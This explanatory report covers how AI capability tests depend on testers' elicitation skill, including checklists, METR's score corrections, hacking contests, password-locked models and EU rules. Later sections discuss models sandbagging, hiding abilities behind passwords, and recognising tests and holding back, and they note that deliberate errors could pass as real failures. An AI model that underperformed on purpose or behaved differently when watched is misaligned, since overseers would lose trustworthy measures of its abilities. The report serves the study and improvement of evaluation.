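### Training, hiring and simpler products

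Most firms that try to fix a lack of expertise train their existing staff. ONS found that 62% of firms that cited missing expertise were training or retraining staff in AI skills, compared with 26% of firms that reported no barriers. These figures don't measure whether the training works, and trials with doctors haven't isolated the effect of AI training either. Training is also limited in most firms, and only 11% of UK firms have trained more than half of their workforce.

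Hiring is rarer. About 2% of the smallest UK firms and 10% of the largest have recruited people with AI skills. In the US, 1% of companies placed almost 90% of the job adverts mentioning AI, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. None of these sources measures what the new employees achieved. Hiring could be the best remedy for a shortage of integration skills, because one engineer can connect a system that hundreds of people then use. It would help less with a shortage of judgement, which a company needs in every department that uses the model.

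The best evidence is for simpler products, though it comes from medicine. The Fitbit chatbot that asked users questions made more accurate diagnoses than the version that let them lead the conversation, and doctors did better with software that compared their assessment with the model's. The furniture maker could buy a similar product for contracts, which would ask for missing amendments and show the contract sentence that supports each answer. Nobody seems to have measured how much such products help in offices. They would mostly replace elicitation skill, so the company would still need people to get the contracts into the system and decide what to do about the results.

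IAB researcher Christian Kagerl advises firms to try AI on specific tasks. A small trial could also show the furniture maker which shortage it has. It could give the model the full text of 30 contracts that its lawyer has already reviewed, including all amendments, and have both Marta and an ordinary buyer use the model to find the renewal terms. If Marta finds far more than the buyer, the company should invest in elicitation, perhaps by sharing her prompts. If both find nearly everything, it should spend the money on getting the other 370 contracts into the model. If the model's answers are right but the buyer keeps rejecting them, the company needs someone who knows contracts to review the answers.

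## How capability tests can depend less on who runs them

Suppose the furniture maker runs its trial on 30 contracts, and both Marta and the ordinary buyer miss most of the renewal terms. Either the model is bad at reading contracts or neither of them knows how to use it, and the result doesn't show which. Safety testers face the same problem with more at stake, since a developer may release a model partly because it scored low on a test of hacking or weapons knowledge.

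High scores are less ambiguous than low ones, because a score is a lower bound on capability whoever wrote the prompt. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can't also establish an upper bound. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of a model, so a failed test is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

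Testers can report how many hours and dollars they spent, but nobody knows how to convert those figures into a share of the model's capability. One team might spend 100 hours rewording a prompt without noticing that the model can't open its files, while another team notices in an afternoon. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, show that a developer's own testing can be a poor guide to what users will find. Companies have a few testers search for jailbreaks before the release deadline, but millions of people can keep looking afterward, and they have often found new ones within hours or days.

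People who build safety tests use "evals gap" to mean the difference between the tests that exist and the tests needed for safety decisions. Elicitation is only part of that gap. Most risks have too few tests, and a good set can take a small team several months to build. More money would fix much of that shortage. It's less clear that money would fix elicitation, because nobody can say what complete elicitation would look like.

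One suggestion is to settle for a forecast of the score that more effort would bring. Suppose a team scores 40% after one week's work, 52% after ten weeks and 58% after a hundred. Each tenfold increase in effort brings half the previous gain, so a thousand weeks might bring 61%, and unlimited effort only about 64%. But this works only if the gains keep shrinking smoothly. Google's Naptime scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflow tests from the 5% that Meta first reported to 71%, with a single attempt at each test, and nobody could have predicted that jump from small improvements to the old prompt. METR's 2026 comparison of scaffolds, however, found almost no change. We would need many more comparisons like these to learn how often big jumps happen.

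### Writing the procedure down

The obvious remedy is a standard protocol, which should at least stop a mediocre tester from making avoidable mistakes. The AI Security Institute spent two months standardising how its teams run elicitation experiments, and turned the result into a checklist. Researchers following it choose a baseline and a type of analysis, then run a pilot study. They look for glaring failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and try known prompting techniques that might help. They also report what didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat it.

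Reporting failed attempts probably does the most to make results depend less on the tester. Experienced testers know many ideas that aren't worth trying, and a shared record gives beginners some of that knowledge from the start. But the institute treats the more intuitive and creative parts of elicitation as evolving norms, which a working group discusses. Skilled testers are likely to have the biggest advantage in those parts, and a checklist can't do much about them.

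The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science focuses on a different mistake, tuning prompts on the same questions that produce the final score. Its guide recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the total for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. Testers don't look at the last set until tuning is over, and they log every change, the reason for it and its effect.

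This protects against inflated scores but makes the results less precise. With 100 questions, only about 25 would be left for the final score. A model that can answer half of questions like these could easily score from 30% to 70% on those 25, compared with 40% to 60% on all 100. The Network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that testers with a very large set of questions can use a smaller share for tuning.

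The guide also includes a quick check of the tester's own set-up before the full run. Testers compare a few results with scores published by the developer or others, and investigate any large discrepancy. This would reveal, for example, that a hosting company was cutting answers short. It doesn't help with a new test, which has no published scores. All of these practices are recent. NIST, the American standards agency, requested comments on similar guidance by the end of March 2026. Its request, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

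### Correcting a score by hand

Under METR's guidelines, testers can correct a score to estimate what the model could do with a moderate amount of extra elicitation, without first doing all of that elicitation.

Testers begin with a set of practice tasks. They fix the most important causes of failure and continue until they have dealt with every major type, or until they have dealt with the top five and new types keep appearing. Then they run the real test, read the record of every failure and sort the failures into METR's three groups:

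- Spurious failures (easily fixed): testers can fix the problem and rerun the task, repair the run and let it continue, or simply count it as a success.
- Real failures (no obvious fix): these stay as failures.
- Trade-offs (a fix may cause trouble elsewhere): testers can treat these as spurious, or try to fix them on the practice tasks and count any that remain as real.

In a made-up example, a model solves 20 of 50 tasks. The tester reads the records of the 30 failures and finds that 12 are spurious, six are trade-offs and 12 are real. The tester then fixes the causes of the spurious failures and reruns those 12 tasks, and the model solves eight.

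| How the tester treats the failures | Tasks solved, out of 50 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 20 | 40% |
| Rerun the spurious failures | 28 | 56% |
| Count the spurious failures as successes | 32 | 64% |
| Count the spurious failures and the trade-offs as successes | 38 | 76% |

METR's rules allow every figure from the second row down, so two honest testers with identical records could report scores 20 points apart. The best figure depends on its use. A safety team might prefer 76%, because overestimating a dangerous ability usually does less harm than missing it. A company deciding whether to buy the model should give more weight to 56%, since its own staff will face the same trade-offs.

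The guidelines limit this discretion. Testers must explain in writing every run that still counts as a failure, and an outsider can check the explanation against the record. Corrections shouldn't lower the total, and METR regards a much lower score after reruns as evidence that somebody is gaming the test. The guidelines also give warning signs for testers who don't realise they're doing badly. A low success rate on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation, and wildly different results on one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, sometimes suggest it too.

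Sorting the failures also takes judgement. METR suggests checking whether the mistakes all go in one direction. If a model always underestimates how hard tasks are, it probably has a bias that a line in the prompt could correct. If it underestimates some tasks and overestimates others, it's more likely to be bad at judging difficulty. METR had not yet run a full test under these guidelines when it published them, so nobody knew how often two testers would sort the same failures the same way.

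At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and don't expect another team to do much better. A tester who has never heard of an obvious trick for raising the score can honestly declare this, so the declaration is weak evidence by itself. METR proposes a much better check, which is to have another team try to improve the score. If the second team gets 70% where the first got 40%, the first score reflected the testers' limits more than the model's.

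### Inviting strangers to try

Petrov and Volkov opened that second attempt to anyone. In March 2025, Palisade Research ran AI tracks at two hacking competitions, where teams entered agents that worked without human help. The prizes totaled $7,500.

| Agent | First contest, out of 20 | Second contest, out of 62 | Reported preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 | About 500 hours |
| Palisade, using Claude Code | 19 | 5 | Existing product with a new prompt |
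| FCT | 19 | – | – |
| Imperturbable | 19 | – | 17 hours |
| Cyagent | 18 | – | – |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | – | – |
| Palisade, using its own scaffold | 14 | 2 | Scaffold from its earlier research |
| Palisade, using Aider | – | 3 | – |

Imperturbable, working alone, spent 17 hours on his agent and matched CAI, a team that had spent about 500. The tie is weak evidence that skill can replace labour, because the first contest was probably too easy to separate the best agents. Palisade also solved 19 tasks with Claude Code, which it had only prompted for this type of puzzle. In the second contest, a week later, CAI solved four times as many tasks as Palisade's Claude Code agent, so some of its 500 hours may have helped there. Imperturbable didn't enter that contest, so we can't tell how his agent would have done.

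Palisade's agents did badly in the second contest partly because their scaffold couldn't interact with external machines, which about two-thirds of the tasks required. This is a spurious failure in METR's sense, and it happened to a team that specialises in elicitation. But roughly 21 tasks needed no outside connection, and the best of Palisade's three agents solved only five.

The best argument for contests is that the organisers themselves were surprised. Palisade had chosen the difficulty of the first contest so that its own scaffold would solve about half the tasks, judging by older puzzles. That scaffold solved 70% and the top four agents solved 95%. If Palisade had tested only its own scaffold, it would have underestimated what AI could do on these tasks by at least 25 percentage points. (Palisade also closed that gap itself by entering a second agent, so an in-house team that tries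 several scaffolds may not need a contest.)

An organisation that chose its testers from a list of well-known names could have missed two of the four top agents in Palisade's contest, CAI and Imperturbable. Palisade invited 14 start-ups, researchers and AI companies, and two accepted. A start-up and three individuals got in touch without an invitation, and they included the people behind CAI and Imperturbable. However, this was one small contest, and many of the well-known names didn't compete.

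Contests cost more than they appear to, because entrants contribute most of the labour. At $100 an hour, 500 hours of work would cost $50,000, although CAI's developers presumably had other uses for their agent. Contests also suit only some tests, because the organiser has to show the tasks to strangers and score the answers quickly. That works for puzzles but not for questions about making a pathogen. A developer may also not want strangers to use a dangerous model before its release, when the results would be most useful.

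### Models with a known answer

A contest compares testers with one another. To find out how far even the best of them fall short, somebody has to know what the model can really do. Researchers can arrange this by training a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. They measure its score with the password, then try to recover the ability without it:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − score when locked) / (score with the password − score when locked)

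If a model scores 70% with the password and 30% without it, a tester who raises the lower score to 60% has recovered three-quarters of the hidden performance.

Hofstätter and colleagues tried several techniques on ordinary password-locked models and on models with a tougher lock based on circuit-breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal processing. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), by Greenblatt and colleagues, studied ordinary locks and focused on fine-tuning, or further training.

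| Technique | What the tester does | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Rewords the request or adds examples | The actual ability on multiple-choice questions with both locks, but not the ability to write code behind the tougher lock |
| Steering | Changes the model's internal signals while it runs | Failed to recover the full ability on multiple-choice questions |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Trains the model on good answers | The only technique that worked on code behind the tougher lock; with ordinary locks, a few good demonstrations were often enough |
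| Reinforcement learning | Rewards the model for better answers | Often high performance with ordinary locks, but less reliably than demonstrations |

Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions but failed on the harder programming test, so a tester who practised only on multiple choice could become badly overconfident. Hofstätter and colleagues also found signs that combining techniques helps, but they recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

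Fine-tuning would make a test depend less on the tester's skill at prompting. But someone must still write the demonstrations, or at least recognise a good answer, and both usually take domain expertise. Greenblatt and colleagues found that a few demonstrations often worked even when they all came from a restricted part of the subject, which reduces this burden. Access is another obstacle, because an outside tester can fine-tune a model only if the developer allows it or has published the model.

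METR suggests, but doesn't require, running the whole test procedure on a password-locked model to check that the lock doesn't change the final score. An organisation could examine its testers in a similar way, by giving ten people the same locked model and the same budget, without mentioning the lock, and comparing how much of the locked capability each one recovers. This would measure elicitation skill almost directly, but nobody appears to have tried it.

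One weakness of such an exam is that researchers put the obstacle there on purpose. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that the failures in their locked models differ from those that might occur naturally. Someone who is good at unlocking models may be no better than average at noticing a missing tool or an ambiguous instruction, which cause many ordinary low scores. It would make sense to include some tasks with faults of that kind.

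### Better than whom?

Testers don't always need to find a model's true limit. Redwood Research points out that if the worry is misuse, they only have to get more out of the model than the people who might misuse it. In its example, a team of 100 full-time contractors would outnumber the lone terrorists likely to try the same thing, and each contractor would probably be more skilled. Comparing the two groups' labour and skill is much easier than working out whether anyone could ever do better.

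But attackers can also copy methods that other people discover. Suppose one user in a thousand would come up with a much better way of prompting a model. A team of 100 contractors picked at random from those users has about a 90% chance of including none of these people (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). A million users would include about a thousand of them, and attackers could copy the method if just one posted it online.

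Redwood answers that the contractors can read the same posts. It accepts that they can't match the whole community of people who work with openly available models, so it recommends repeating the tests as public methods improve. If the score rises to a dangerous level, the developer can restrict the model, but only while the model stays on the developer's own computers. Once people have downloaded it, the developer can no longer do anything about any danger a later test reveals.

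Testers can also have advantages that attackers lack. Barnett and Thiergart mention access to a version of the model without safety training and the ability to fine-tune it. They think these advantages probably let testers outperform amateurs, but not necessarily a government with its own specialists, whose abilities are secret. Testers also lose these advantages if somebody steals the model.

None of this covers the risk that a model will, on its own initiative, use an ability it didn't show in the test. Even a team that can use the model's abilities better than any human attacker may use them less well than the model itself. To address this risk, a developer needs some reason to think the model wasn't underperforming in the test.

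Redwood gives one reason that sandbagging, or deliberately failing tasks, is hard to keep up. A model that fails only a few important tasks will produce an odd pattern of results, because models usually do well on easy problems and worse on hard ones. If it fails many tasks, its failures will conflict with engineers' efforts to improve it, and ordinary training will probably remove the behavior. The argument is weaker for unusual abilities, such as fooling the tools researchers use to inspect a model's internal workings, since nobody knows what a normal score would be.

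Fine-tuning can also miss some of a model's ability. In RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. An agent trained to imitate the experts might give up a strategy that suits it better and score lower as a result. Experiments with password-locked models can't detect this problem, because they only check whether testers can recover a known level of performance.

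### Models that recognise a test

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warned testers that a model may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. It advises them to report any case where a model remarks that it might be in a test, and to discuss how this could have affected the results. A model may also recognize a test without saying so, and how to measure this is still an open research question.

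This is a problem for every remedy so far, because they all work by reducing differences between testers. Suppose ten teams follow the same protocol and all get a score of 30%. If the model holds back whenever a task looks like a test, all ten scores will be too low, even though they agree. METR's sorting could make this worse, since a deliberate error in reasoning looks like a real failure and testers would leave it uncorrected. A hacking contest is especially easy to recognize as a test because of its artificial puzzles and hidden flags. And learning to unlock models that researchers trained to hide an ability may not teach them much about a model that hides one without such training.

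A model that detects it is being tested may score higher or lower than it otherwise would. It might try harder, as students usually do in an exam. Testers don't know which way the score is off, so the result is harder to interpret. Tasks taken from real work, with the messy files and vague requests that users send, would help. People who use models every day may be good at writing these tasks, although that's a guess.

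### What the rules require of testers

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires developers who sign it to use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the relevant scenario, which is essentially Redwood's comparison. They must also match how people will probably use the model, for example by giving it similar tools and an equivalent scaffold.

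The Code's provisions on resources are among its most useful. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. Developers must also provide enough computing for long runs and repeats, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that might artificially lower a score. A team with more time might have caught a fault like Palisade's missing connection.

Twenty days may still be short compared with the time a serious attacker could spend. The Code's rules on protecting models from theft describe a threat from about ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. The Code doesn't apply that description to elicitation, but if a similar group of ten spent three months trying to misuse a model, they would put in about 630 person-days, compared with 100 for a team of five testers working for the suggested 20 days.

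The Code treats the doctorate and its alternatives as only "indicative" qualifications, and it requires a testing team to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk. Independent outside testers need significant domain expertise as well as technical skill and experience in testing models, which comes closer to rewarding practice. But the Code doesn't say how to measure that skill, so developers will probably judge it from CVs.

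Strict standards could also lead to less outside testing. Developers normally have to bring in outside testers, but they may go without if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, finds nobody with adequate qualifications. They must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. A developer who reads "adequate" narrowly could reject a capable self-taught tester and end up with no outside tester.

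*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a lobbying paper, objected to the emphasis on credentials before the Code was final. It was sent to Germany's economy ministry on 8 April 2025, according to the Bundestag's register of lobbyists (Bundestag, 2025). The paper argues that requirements like a PhD favour one type of tester without evidence that such people do the job better. It adds that in large organisations one team may design a test while security staff or other engineers run it. These are good points, but the paper also recommends making outside testing voluntary and dropping the rules on qualifications until verifiable standards exist. That would leave developers free to use testers with neither credentials nor demonstrated skill.

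Developers can also choose not to sign the Code and show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission was due to start enforcing that law on 2 August 2026.

Developers' reports have varied a lot in how much they say about elicitation. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight companies had published on the subject by November 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their methods. The comparison lists "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Those five may have done careful work without reporting it, and any of the eight may have changed its practice since.

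Even the fuller reports differ in how easily an outsider could judge the effort. Anthropic reported that it had studied failures on its weapons-related tests and changed the prompts in response. Google DeepMind gave its budgets for tests of AI research: 43 runs of 45 minutes in one set-up and 16 runs of two hours in another, or about 32 hours in each. OpenAI reported using special versions of its model, scaffolds and prompting "where relevant", but did not specify which tests each applied to. These entries all concern techniques, which either an expert or someone trying them for the first time could have applied.

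Some company safety frameworks have relied on a "safety buffer", a margin between the level of ability that triggers a warning and the level that would be dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart found the idea in the first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. A buffer can protect against mediocre elicitation only if it's larger than the elicitation gap, which nobody can measure directly.

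Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose in *Declare and Justify* that regulators make developers state and justify their assumptions, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate. This would shift attention from the testers' qualifications to the quality of their work. But Barnett and Thiergart think that many such assumptions can't yet be justified well. A developer might also just write "we used state-of-the-art methods" unless the rule demanded something specific, such as the result of a second team's attempt at elicitation.

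People currently qualify under the rules mostly through credentials and years of experience, which are only indirect evidence of skill. The Code's route for people who have designed a published, established test comes closest to requiring a demonstration of skill, but someone can design an excellent test and be mediocre at getting a model to pass it. A practical exam would be more informative. A testing organisation could give applicants 17 hours with an older model and some unpublished tasks on which its best staff have already achieved a high score. It would still need subject experts, because an applicant who gets a good answer about virology from a model may not recognise that it is good.

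### Recording experience in uplift studies

Governments and developers use human uplift studies to estimate how much a model would help an untrained person do something dangerous. The participants use the model themselves, so their skill with it affects the result even if the researchers do everything right. "Untrained" usually means untrained in the subject matter, so a novice may still have experience with AI models. In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, some of the novices had already worked on prompts or on testing models.

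The average gain depends on how many such people take part:

average gain = (share with tool experience × their gain) + (share without × their gain)

Suppose a model raises the scores of experienced users by 30 percentage points and everyone else's by 10. If half the participants are experienced, the study will report an average gain of 20 points. In a population where only one person in ten is experienced, the average gain would be 12. For a determined group that had practised for months, it would be closer to 30. A reader who sees only the 20-point average can't work out either of the other figures, and the 30-point gain may matter most for safety.

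Researchers could record tool experience with little effort by asking participants how many hours they had used AI models in the past month, which tools they had used and the most complicated thing they had done with them. These answers can be wrong, as METR discovered when a developer misreported more than 100 hours with Cursor, so a short exercise with a model on an unrelated subject would help check them. Researchers should do this before they assign people to groups, so they can put equal numbers of experienced users in each.

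Most studies would still be too small to show whether experienced people gain more, because detecting a 10-point difference between two groups' gains takes about four times as many participants as detecting an average gain of 10 points. But if every study recorded experience in the same way, researchers could combine the results. They could also update old estimates as the public gets more practice.
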